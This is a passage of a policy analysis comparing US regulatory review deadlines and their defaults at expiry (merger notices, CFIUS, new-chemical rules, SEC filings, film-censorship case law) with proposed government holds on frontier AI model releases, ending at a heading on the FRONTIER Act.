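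The new form more than tripled the time and expense of filing by the FTC's own account, according to the National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had sued before the form took effect. It argued that the FTC had exceeded its powers and failed to justify the burden, according to Katten's *FTC Reverts to Prior HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denies Stay*. On 12 February 2026 a federal judge in Texas agreed and struck the form down. The statute lets the FTC require information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a merger may be illegal, and the judge found that the FTC had not shown that the additions met that test.

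The FTC appealed. WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026) describes one of its arguments, that the judge wrongly demanded evidence of a harmful merger that the extra information would have prevented. An agency can rarely produce such evidence when it writes a rule, because it has not yet seen the information. This would be even harder for a regulator writing the first list of safety tests for AI models, because there would be no past releases on which the tests could have been tried. Congress could avoid this problem by putting the core of the list in the statute.

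The appeal was still pending when the FTC published its report for 2025. The court of appeals has refused to suspend the judge's ruling during the appeal, so the agencies have gone back to the old form, although companies may use the new one. In March 2026 the agencies asked the public how a replacement might work better.

A longer form does not necessarily shorten the whole process. Akin thinks that companies took longer to prepare their filings under the 2025 rules, which probably lengthened the time from announcement to decision. The agencies had more information when the waiting period began, but it began later. The developer in the invented case would face the same trade-off if it had to submit every test result before the clock could start. It might then send the notice in April instead of on 2 March, and miss its launch date without anyone imposing a hold.

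### How CFIUS reviews a foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal departments and White House offices, with the Treasury in the chair. It examines foreign investments in American businesses, and some purchases of land, for risks to national security. Its review has up to four stages, each with its own deadline:

| Stage | Time limit | How the stage can end |
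|---|---|---|
| Assessment of a short declaration | 30 days | CFIUS clears the deal, asks for a full notice, starts a review itself, or tells the companies that it can't reach a conclusion |
| Review of a full notice | 45 days | CFIUS clears the deal or opens an investigation |
| Investigation | 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | CFIUS clears the deal or refers it to the President, or the companies withdraw |
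| Decision by the President | 15 days | The President announces whether he will suspend or prohibit the deal |

A *declaration* is a short filing meant for simpler deals, and companies may skip it and file a full notice. A full notice can take 105 days to get through the remaining stages, or 120 if CFIUS uses its one 15-day extension. Companies that begin with a declaration and then have to file a notice can spend another 30 days on that first stage. Each step lets CFIUS clear the simple cases and keep its time for the others. A deal that involves critical infrastructure or control by a foreign government goes on to an investigation unless CFIUS determines that it will not harm national security.

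CFIUS received 140 declarations and 207 full notices in 2025, according to its annual report. It cleared 92 of the declarations and asked for a full notice in 36 cases. It opened investigations into 114 of the notices, or 55%. By comparison, 2.1% of mergers receive a second request, but CFIUS sees a smaller and more sensitive group of deals. CFIUS can also clear a deal on conditions, such as limits on who may see certain technology or a requirement to keep certain operations in the United States, and did so for 15 notices.

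CFIUS usually took the full 30 days it was allowed to answer a declaration, with an average of 30.1 days and a median of 30. (An answer can come after day 30 when that day falls on a weekend or holiday.) Before that period began, companies waited an average of 6.87 days for CFIUS to accept their completed declarations. A developer planning a launch around a review of "up to 30 days" would do well to allow at least five weeks.

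### What silence means to CFIUS

Merger law forbids companies to close a deal until the waiting period ends. CFIUS's deadlines have less effect on the deal, because outside certain sensitive categories companies file by choice, and CFIUS can examine a deal that has already closed. Companies file mainly to obtain a *safe harbour*, which means that once CFIUS has concluded its action on a deal, neither it nor the President will reopen the matter unless, for example, the companies gave false information or broke the conditions of the clearance.

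Companies get a safe harbour only when the review is concluded. If CFIUS let a deadline pass without saying anything, no order would stop the deal, but the government could return to it years later. CFIUS's power to call in a transaction never expires, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out. The same would follow if the President announced nothing within his 15 days, though the law requires him to decide and to make the decision public. In either case, the companies could close the deal, but at their own risk.

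At the declaration stage, CFIUS may officially tell the companies that it cannot reach a conclusion and that they may file a full notice. Lawyers call this reply "the shrug", according to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS Annual Report 2025* (2026), and 11 declarations received it in 2025. Later in the process, an unresolved concern moves the case from review to investigation, and then from investigation to the President.

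A comparable rule for AI would let a developer release its model when the review period ended, but the government could still order it off the market. That could work for a model the developer runs on its own machines, because the developer would have a strong incentive to seek clearance before investing in the launch. Such an order would do little about a model whose weights are already public.

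### Withdrawing a notice and filing it again

CFIUS may extend an investigation only once, by 15 days, and only in extraordinary circumstances. It did so for eight notices in 2025. Companies withdrew 61 of that year's notices and filed new ones in 51 instances, 14 of them in 2026. Each new notice starts another 45-day review, which a 45-day investigation can follow, so refiling can add 90 days.

Companies may withdraw a notice only if CFIUS agrees. Of the 61 withdrawals, 58 came after the investigation had begun. In most cases CFIUS had already told the companies that their deal posed a risk to national security, and they wanted more time to consider CFIUS's conditions. Sometimes the terms of the deal had changed enough to need a new notice. Companies refiled in all but ten cases. They abandoned those ten deals, seven because of the security concerns and three for commercial reasons.

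The companies make the request to refile, but CFIUS has most of the bargaining power. When an investigation is about to end without agreement, the alternative to refiling is often a referral to the President, who may prohibit the deal. The companies would rather keep negotiating, and CFIUS avoids having to recommend a prohibition while a compromise is still possible. Both sides therefore have reasons to use refiling to get around the strict limit Congress set on extensions.

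Companies withdrew and refiled 18% of notices in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 25% in 2025, according to Clifford Chance, while the number of formal extensions rose from one to two to eight. These shares understate how common refiling is among deals, because each refiling adds another notice to the total. For instance, Chinese investors filed the most notices in 2025, but investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada led when CFIUS counted each deal only once.

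Part of the latest increase may come from the federal government's shutdown. When Congress fails to provide funding, the law pauses CFIUS's deadlines until funding resumes, as happened from 1 October to 12 November 2025. CFIUS puts the total time lost to such lapses at more than 120 days. The committee then had a backlog, and some companies probably refiled to give it more time. CFIUS reports that it cleared 67% of deals in the first stage, within 30 days for a declaration or 45 for a notice, but it doesn't count the paused days, which companies still had to wait through.

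### Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel

The sale of U.S. Steel shows how far a deadline can move within the rules. On 18 December 2023, Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy the company for $14.9 billion. The steelworkers' union opposed the sale. In March 2024, a presidential election year, President Biden said publicly that U.S. Steel should remain American-owned, although CFIUS had not yet finished reviewing the deal.

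In September 2024, with a deadline approaching, CFIUS allowed Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel to withdraw their notice and file again. The new notice started a review and investigation of up to 90 days, which moved the decision past the November election. On 23 December, CFIUS told the President that its members could not agree. He had 15 days to decide, and he prohibited the purchase on 3 January 2025.

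His order gave the companies 30 days to abandon the deal, unless CFIUS allowed them longer. They sued, and CFIUS extended the deadline to 18 June. In April the new President, Donald Trump, told CFIUS to start a new review of the purchase and advise him within 45 days. On 13 June he changed the order to allow the sale if the companies signed a national security agreement with the government. They signed it and completed the deal on the 18 June deadline.

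The whole process took exactly 18 months, although a review should last at most 120 days once CFIUS accepts a notice. Refiling, the extra months allowed for abandoning the deal, and the second review each added to the delay. CFIUS's report for 2025 almost certainly refers to this deal, without naming the companies, when it describes a deal from 2024 that a President prohibited in 2025 and that CFIUS then reviewed again and settled with an agreement.

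CFIUS was still divided after the refiling, and the outcome changed after an election brought in a new President, so the extra time did more than let the reviewers finish their work. A supporter of the final agreement could say that the delay saved a valuable investment by allowing time for better conditions. But neither company could have predicted the date or the result from the statute. Such a deadline would be even less useful to an AI developer planning a March launch, because a model can fall behind its competitors within a few months.

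### Judges and Presidents

The FTC and the Justice Department need a court to block a merger, and CFIUS needs the President to prohibit an investment. The FDA, by contrast, decides for itself when to lift a clinical hold.

The threat of a decision by a court or the President is usually enough to end a dispute before it reaches them. In fiscal year 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department acted against 18 deals, but they went to court without a settlement already in hand in only five. In the other cases, the companies settled, restructured the deal or abandoned it. In CFIUS reviews, companies abandoned seven notices over security concerns, and the President prohibited two deals.

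The agency can lose when a merger dispute reaches a judge. In March 2025 the FTC sued to stop the investment firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices. The judge refused to block the deal after a 250-day case, although GTCR sold part of a competing business during the case. In August 2025 the FTC sued to stop Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve, which developed a heart valve. The court issued an injunction, and Edwards abandoned the deal. That case took 157 days, according to Dechert.

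The reviewer's burden of proof matters as much as who decides. When the FTC seeks a preliminary injunction, it has traditionally argued that serious and difficult questions that call for a thorough investigation are enough to pause a merger. The Justice Department usually seeks a permanent injunction and has to prove that the merger would break the law. The committee in the invented case has two conflicting scores and no explanation, so it could probably meet the FTC's test but not the Justice Department's. A statute that sent disputed AI holds to a judge would need to specify the standard of proof.

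The President can decide much faster than a court and has access to secret intelligence. He also has interests of his own, as in the steel case, when Biden announced his view before CFIUS had given its advice. A judge is more independent, but since 2015 courts have taken an average of 190 days from complaint to decision in FTC merger cases and 251 days in Justice Department merger cases. If a judge took as long to decide whether a 30-day hold on a model was justified, the model would have to stay off the market for at least six months.

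## What silence means when the clock runs out

A review can reach its deadline without a decision. The reviewers may disagree, run short of staff, lose their funding or never open the file. The rules then have to determine whether the company may release the model.

### Four defaults

Suppose the hold in the invented case reaches 8 April and the committee still doesn't know which test score to believe. The default at expiry could take any of four forms:

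| Default | What happens after 8 April | Who can change that | Where US law uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The developer may release the model, and silence counts as approval | Nobody, unless another law applies | Building projects in California |
| Refusal | The model stays unreleased | The committee, by approving it | FDA replies to sponsors whose trials are on hold |
| Permission with a reserved right to sue | The developer may release the model at its own risk | The government, by going to court | Large mergers after the waiting period |
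| Automatic referral | A higher body, such as the board, takes over the decision | The higher body | Foreign investments that CFIUS can't clear |

Under a deemed approval rule, silence counts as permission. OpenAI has proposed a version for AI in which a developer may release its model if the government's evaluator misses the deadline.

One danger of deemed approval, as California's experience shows, is that outsiders may not know a deadline is about to pass. The state treats a building project as approved if the local authority takes too long to decide. In a 1986 case, the City of Ojai had missed its deadline, and a developer sued to make it approve his project. The city replied that approval without public notice would violate the neighbours' rights. According to Abbott & Kindermann's *Take Notice* (2006), the court held that the city could not use its own failure to give notice as a defence.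 A year later the legislature changed the law so that silence counts as approval only after the public has had the required notice. If the authority won't give that notice, the applicant may, with a warning that the project will be approved unless the authority acts within 60 days. A similar rule for AI would make a developer announce the date a hold was due to lapse, so that outside researchers who knew of a danger could speak up in time.

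A reserved right to sue is useful only if a court can still undo the release, which it can't once the weights are public. If the decision is referred to a higher body, that body may also fail to decide, so the rules need a deadline and a default for it too.

### The case for deemed approval

Supporters of deemed approval argue that delay is harmful, that a reviewer with no deadline has little reason to decide, and that a fixed end date limits how long anyone can block a release for political or commercial reasons.

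Legion, a small company that builds AI tools for lawyers, sued the US government over the export controls that halted access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut off access for everyone while it worked out how to comply. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* quotes Legion's complaint that ground lost to competitors during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact". Some of Legion's programmers were Canadians working from Canada, so they remained cut off even after Anthropic restored one of the models, Fable 5, with nationality checks. Legion has every reason to describe its losses as grave, since it is suing, but the case illustrates how the delay from a hold also harms customers, who have no part in the review and can't speed it up.

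Delay can also reduce safety. The advocacy group Encode reports the argument that barriers to release extend the time companies have advanced models that independent experts can't examine. A hold that allows outside testing would avoid most of this problem.

But if silence means permission, the developer no longer loses by being slow, and can hold back information until the deadline is close. The testing team in the invented case could send its explanation on the afternoon of 7 April, along with thousands of pages of test logs, and the launch would be lawful the next day even if nobody had read them. Under a default of refusal, the same tactic would only delay the launch. Deemed approval is much easier to defend if the clock starts only once the reviewer has the documents, as it does after a second request in merger law.

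The claim about reviewers' incentives has some support in ordinary administrative law. If Congress sets no deadline, a federal agency need only act "within a reasonable time", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, which adds that agencies need some time to reach reasoned decisions. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) describes deadlines as one of the basic ways to control agencies. An ordinary deadline is fairly weak, however, because an agency that misses it may face nothing worse than criticism, whereas under deemed approval it loses the power to decide the case.

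That threat does not help a reviewer who has too few people to do the work. An agency with five qualified testers and eight models to examine will approve some of them by default, however much its managers want to decide. Opponents of the review could also defeat it without repealing anything, by cutting the agency's budget until most of its deadlines passed without a decision. If the default were refusal, the same cuts would block those releases, and developers would probably lobby to restore the money, which they have no such reason to do under deemed approval.

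Recent evidence shows that bad motives are a real danger. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that the label did not rest on a credible threat and was retaliation for the company's public criticism of the government during contract negotiations, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. Commercial motives could also distort the decisions of a company's own committee, if an executive wanted to delay a colleague's model in favour of his own. A fixed end to a hold limits the damage without anyone having to prove the motive.

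The cap applies equally to holds imposed in good faith, such as the FDA's hold on GH001. A reviewer who is right about a danger but can't yet prove it loses the hold on the same day as one who acted out of spite. An end date doesn't fully protect against spite either, since a 30-day hold in the wrong month can ruin a launch. Requiring written reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a judge would address spite more directly, without releasing a dangerous model just because a month had passed.

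### New chemicals before and after 2016

US chemicals law has treated a regulator's silence on new chemicals both as permission and as refusal. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days in advance. If the agency did nothing in that time, the company could start production.

The EPA issued formal findings on the risk of only about 20% of the new chemicals submitted under the old law. It "dropped" the other 80% from further review and let them go to market. Staff may have looked at many of those chemicals and reasonably seen nothing to worry about. But because the agency issued no finding, a customer, a neighbour of the factory or a later regulator could not tell which chemicals it considered safe and which it had lacked the time or data to assess.

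In June 2016 Congress reversed the default, so a company can no longer make a new chemical until the EPA has made a finding on the chemical's risk to health and the environment. Congress kept the 90-day deadline, but the agency now had to make findings on every notice instead of a fifth of them, which it describes as roughly five times the work.

The EPA could not keep up. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, found that the EPA typically met the deadline less than 10% of the time in reviews completed from 2017 to 2022. Early in 2026 the American Chemistry Council, an industry association that campaigns for faster reviews, counted 446 new chemicals under review, of which 409 had been waiting for more than 90 days and 307 for a year or more. A count of pending cases exaggerates the typical wait, because a chemical that takes two years is in the queue far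 longer than one that takes two months. But GAO's figure, which does not have this flaw and comes from a body with no stake in the outcome, also shows that most decisions were late.

Some manufacturers said that slow reviews had damaged their relations with customers and kept them out of markets. The delays could also favour chemicals already on sale over new ones that might be safer, according to GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed*. A hold on an AI model can have a roughly similar effect. If a developer has fixed a security flaw in its next model, a hold on that model keeps customers on the flawed one.

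The new default was not the only cause of the backlog. Congress also multiplied the workload when it changed the default, and poor management made things worse. In January 2025 GAO reported that the programme had no systematic way to manage its performance and recommended that it create one. GAO also noted that the EPA's handling of toxic chemicals had been on its list of high-risk government programmes since 2009, seven years before the reform. With enough staff and better management, the agency might have met many more of its deadlines.

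A deadline can put pressure on reviewers even when nothing is approved automatically if they miss it. Internal complaints alleged that the EPA was putting the 90-day limit ahead of possible safety risks, and the agency's inspector general investigated. Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA's New Chemicals Review Process* reports that the investigation found inconsistencies in the reviews and too few resources to run them as intended. The complaints don't prove that haste led the agency to approve a harmful chemical, but drafters who choose refusal as the default shouldn't assume that reviewers will feel free to take their time.

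The chemicals record supports critics of deemed approval, because most products reached the market without a finding when silence meant permission. It also supports the defenders of deemed approval, because most decisions were late when silence meant refusal, and a frontier model that waited a year for a decision would be obsolete before its release. A reviewer of frontier models might keep up better, since it would see far fewer models each year than the EPA sees chemicals, though each review could be harder. It could also follow the FDA and reserve refusal for cases where its staff had found a specific problem.

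### Why companies give up automatic approval

Companies that sell shares to the public almost always give up their right to automatic approval. Before the sale, a company must file a registration statement, a long document about its business and finances, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under section 8(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, the statement takes effect 20 calendar days after filing unless the SEC intervenes, and the company may then sell its shares. To give up this right, companies put a sentence on the cover page, called a *delaying amendment*, that postpones the effective date until the SEC has reviewed the document and declared it effective. Latham & Watkins' *SEC Shutdown* notes that companies do not normally use the 20-day route while the SEC is open.

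One reason is the share price, which a company usually sets at the last moment because the market may move. SEC Rule 430A lets the company leave the price out of the registration statement, but ordinarily only if the SEC formally declares the statement effective, as Olshan's *SEC Updates Guidance for Issuers to Launch their IPOs* (2025) explains. A company that relied on the 20 days would have to commit to a price almost three weeks ahead.

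A company that goes ahead without a formal answer also takes on legal risk. SEC staff may review the registration statement afterwards, and the agency can issue a stop order, which suspends it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Implications of Government Shutdown on Securities Transactions* (2025) advised companies to weigh time pressure against that risk and the flexibility a delaying amendment gives them. The company also remains liable for false or misleading statements, so it would rather have an SEC reviewer find a mistake before the sale than have investors find it later.

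The automatic route became important when the federal government shut down on 1 October 2025. The SEC stopped reviewing most filings and could no longer declare registration statements effective. On 9 October its staff announced that they would not recommend action against companies that removed the delaying amendment and still left out the price. The companies could give a price range and add the final figure later but had to wait the 20 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *What to Know About the Effect of the U.S. Government Shutdown* (2025). Fenwick expected the change to help mainly companies whose reviews were almost finished when the government closed (*SEC Allows Registration Statements to Take Effect During Government Shutdown*).

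In the sixth week of the shutdown, Cleary Gottlieb's *Taking the Plunge* (2025) reported that companies were turning to automatic effectiveness and that the stock exchanges were willing to allow it under some conditions. Mondaq's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Issues Guidance Following Government Shutdown* (2025) reported that companies filed more than 900 registration statements of all kinds before the government reopened, leaving the SEC with a backlog. The staff returned on 13 November and chose not to block statements that were already counting down to automatic effectiveness, according to *Corp Fin Issues Timely Post-Shutdown Guidance* (2025). Companies did not have to restore the delaying amendment, though Winston & Strawn's *Back in Business* noted that the usual liability rules still applied. After the previous long shutdown, in 2018 and 2019, many companies had put the amendment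 back once the SEC reopened.

The 20-day rule kept some share sales moving when no reviewer was available. But it worked for ordinary public offerings only because SEC officials relaxed the pricing requirement. A default that nobody uses in normal times may have practical obstacles in an emergency, and an AI statute should remove those obstacles in advance.

Companies wait for the SEC because going ahead early exposes them to later review and to lawsuits. An AI developer would have a similar reason to wait only if the government could order a model off the market, or if people harmed by the model could recover their losses. Without these risks, a developer under pressure to launch would probably use every automatic approval it got.

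The 2025 government shutdown stopped the clock on CFIUS reviews but not on securities filings. If an agency had put a 30-day hold on a model on 1 October 2025 and the clock had kept running, the hold would have lapsed on 31 October, twelve days before the government reopened.

### Freedman v. Maryland

In the United States, the Constitution may require a government hold to have a fixed end. The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of a *prior restraint*, an official ban on speech before it takes place. If releasing a model counts as speech, a government hold is a prior restraint. The First Amendment limits only the government, so it does not prevent a company from letting its own committee delay a launch.

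The leading case on how long officials may hold up speech arose in Maryland, which required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who owned a theatre in Baltimore, refused to submit *Revenge at Daybreak*. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland* describes it as an unobjectionable French film about the Irish revolution. The state admitted it would have licensed the film, but convicted him for showing it without submitting it first.

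Maryland's law set no time limit for the censorship board. If the board rejected a film, the cinema could not show it until it had won an appeal. In the only reported case with known dates, the first court ruling took four months and the final victory took six. The state's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case, but by then the films had missed months of showings.

In 1965 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed Freedman's conviction. It allowed states to require that films be submitted before they were shown, but only with certain safeguards. The censor must prove that the film is not protected speech. Within a "specified brief period", the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it. Until the court rules, a restraint may only preserve the existing situation for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision. The court's final ruling must also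 come promptly. Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, would have banned film censorship altogether, however quick it was.

These safeguards would rule out some of the four defaults for a government hold. Refusal would fail because the agency's silence would keep the model off the market indefinitely. Referral to the President would also fail, since the Court accepted only a judge's decision as a valid final restraint. Permission with a reserved right to sue comes closest to meeting the safeguards, as long as the agency has to sue before the hold ends. The judge would then have to rule much faster than in merger cases, because the Court called for decisions considerably quicker than Maryland's.

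The Court did not set a number of days, but it cited with approval a New York law on obscene books under which a judge held a hearing one day after the two sides had stated their cases and ruled within two days after that. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the Supreme Court struck down a Chicago ordinance that gave officials 50 to 57 days to finish their process and did not provide for a prompt court decision. A 30-day hold is shorter than that, but a 30-day extension would make it longer. A court might allow more time for a model, because testers may need weeks to explain a strange result, while a censor can watch a film in two hours.

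The justices also considered release dates. Cinemas schedule films well in advance, and an owner who won in court too late might miss the best time to show the film. The Court therefore suggested letting owners submit a film early enough to resolve any dispute before the opening, so they could advertise the date with confidence. With two months' notice instead of two weeks, the committee in the invented case could have examined the test scores without delaying the launch.

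### Whether model weights count as speech

All this applies only if the First Amendment covers the release of a model, and legal writers disagree about that. The nearest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but export rules required a government licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the source code, the version programmers write and read, was protected speech. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a new ruling. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) notes that the case never produced a final appellate verdict.

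Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights fall outside even Bernstein's reasoning. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, but weights only instruct a machine, and even a skilled engineer can't tell what they mean by reading them. He borrows an analogy from fellow law professor Orin Kerr: handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not turn padlocks into speech. He allows some exceptions. A ban on sharing weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate the rights of players.

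Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think that weights are probably unprotected, but they expect courts to protect the text that people produce with a model, as an amplified form of the user's own speech. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, goes further, arguing that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that a developer exercises editorial control, like a publisher, when it chooses training data and sets a model's guardrails. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, reject both protections for a model's output. They argue that the output is not speech because a model has no intentions, and that users therefore have no free-speech right to receive it.

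If courts accept both Rozenshtein's argument and Barthold's, the government could more easily stop a developer from publishing weights, which nobody can take back, than from offering an app, which the developer can switch off at any time. That would suit a safety regulator fairly well. But the distinction may be hard to maintain in practice, because people publish weights so that others can produce text with them.

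Even if releasing a model is speech, the government might not need all of Freedman's safeguards. Courts are more lenient with *content-neutral* rules, which limit when, where or how people speak regardless of what they say. Mark and Scher think a licensing system based on content-neutral safety tests could do without special procedures. They note that courts have often upheld limits on software because the limits were aimed at what the code does. In 2024, for instance, a federal appeals court in *Matthew Green v. DOJ* refused to strike down a ban on breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. A computer scientist and an inventor had challenged the ban as a prior restraint.

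The test in the invented case, which measures how much a model helps an amateur break into a network, is arguably about conduct. A test of whether a model will write instructions for a biological weapon is harder to describe that way, because a court could see it as a rule against certain text. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher believe it could, relying on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful negotiation, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

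The burden of proof would probably cause a regulator more trouble than the time limit. An agency that imposed a hold because of two conflicting scores would, in effect, be asking the developer to prove that its model was safe, but under Freedman the agency has to justify the restraint. The conflicting scores might support a pause of a few weeks while the agency prepared its case, but by the end it would need real evidence.

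*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible advice for a legislature that wants its law to survive, since a court could otherwise strike down the system just as a dangerous model was about to appear. The drawback is that some models would go on sale before anyone had explained a worrying result. Under such a law, a government agency that imposed the hold in the invented case would have had until 8 April to take its evidence to a judge or let the launch go ahead.

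## Review clocks the US government has used or proposed for frontier models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which invites developers to give the government early access to a model for up to 30 days. It was the closest thing to a federal review period for frontier models in 2026.

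Three other designs are only proposals. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require a government evaluation but let the developer decide whether to release the model. Anthropic's framework (2026) describes several ways a government could block dangerous models. The *FRONTIER Act*, a US House of Representatives bill from July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency.

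| Choice | Executive order | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop a release | Nobody | Nobody | An agency, or a court at its request | The Secretary of Commerce |
| On what grounds | None | None | Missing or poor evaluations, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| What starts the clock | The developer gives the government access | Not stated | Not stated | The developer receives the order |
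| Length | Up to 30 days | A period set by law, with no number given | "A set period" for emergency measures, with no number given | Up to 45 days, then 90 |
| Extension | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | Any number of renewals, each up to 90 days |
| Default at expiry | The developer may release | The developer may release | Emergency measures end unless a court upholds them | The developer may release |
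| Who can act after expiry | Nobody, under the order | Nobody, under the blueprint | A court | The Secretary, if the facts have changed |

Only the executive order and the bill give a number of days, and of the two, only the bill includes the power to stop a release. The order gives officials access to a model for 30 days but doesn't let them hold it back.

### The executive order's 30 days

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the abandoned draft asked for 90 days of access, while the industry reportedly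 wanted 14. The signed order gives no reason for choosing 30 days.

Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", organisations that receive it early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. News reports usually describe the 30 days as a period before public release, but the order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. If the developer in the invented case had wanted to give its partners the model on 16 March, it would have had to give the government access on 14 February to allow the full 30 days. The public launch would have come later still.

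The order also gives officials no power to act on what they find. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. A developer may therefore go ahead on day 31 even if the reviewers have not finished or have serious concerns. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue to enforce the time limit if officials asked for another month.

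The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify for review, using a classified benchmark of their ability to attack computer systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. The model in the invented case might well qualify, because its two conflicting scores came from a hacking test. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had only ordinary hacking skills would probably not qualify.

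The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August an official said it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell when the 30 days start or whether the government can ask for more.

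### OpenAI's deadline for the evaluator

OpenAI has proposed requiring the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, before public release. The requirement would begin once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would test what a model can do, examine its safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

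The law would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or other resources, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers could also share the model with outside testers before or during the review.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that takes its title from OpenAI's document, Khan (2026) argues that the plan's soundness depends mainly on the deadline combined with CAISI's limited funding. The requirement would bind developers least when CAISI had the most work. Khan estimates that an earlier House draft implied funding of about $100 million a year, and she expects CAISI's main difficulty to be hiring experts, because AI companies can pay them more. She proposes a time-limited extension whenever CAISI is late.

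CAISI could not stop the launch even if it finished on time, so the missed deadline matters less than it first appears. If CAISI established on 10 March that the higher of the two test scores was right, the developer could still launch on 16 March, as long as it published that finding and its response. A late evaluation does deprive the public of information, which can be worth a short delay because customers might avoid a model with a bad report, and a court might later ask why the developer had ignored it. An extension of two or three weeks would preserve most of that benefit, provided the law allowed only one.

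Khan finds the design weakest against the worst dangers, because publicity doesn't prevent a release and a later lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe. She also recognises that the design protects developers from a single government censor who decides what they may release.

### Anthropic's options for blocking a model

Anthropic's framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator to check their conclusions.

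A government agency would then look for any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not qualified or independent enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. It could also seek a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation, which would be a veto because it has no end date.

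The rule about the evaluator's time works as a flexible minimum review period. A developer that gave its evaluator a weekend to examine a new model would probably break the rule, while a simple update might need only a few days of review. But neither side would know in advance how many days were enough, so a developer planning a launch might prefer a fixed number, even a long one.

Anthropic is unsure how much power the agency should have and offers lawmakers several possible limits. One would make the agency sue for every remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, temporary measures could take effect first, but they would end after a set period unless a court upheld them. This option comes closest to what the Supreme Court required in *Freedman*, because the government has to go to court and the restraint ends by default. The bill Anthropic has circulated takes the same approach and would let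 only a federal judge suspend a model.

Another possible limit would let the agency act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. In the invented case, the agency could not then stop the launch just because two scores conflicted. It could do so only if the developer or the evaluator concluded that the danger was significant, or if the evaluator complained that it had not had time to explain the scores. This would protect developers from a hostile official, but the government would depend on the judgment of an evaluator whom the developer may have chosen. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may shop for lenient evaluators and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

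### An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, day by day

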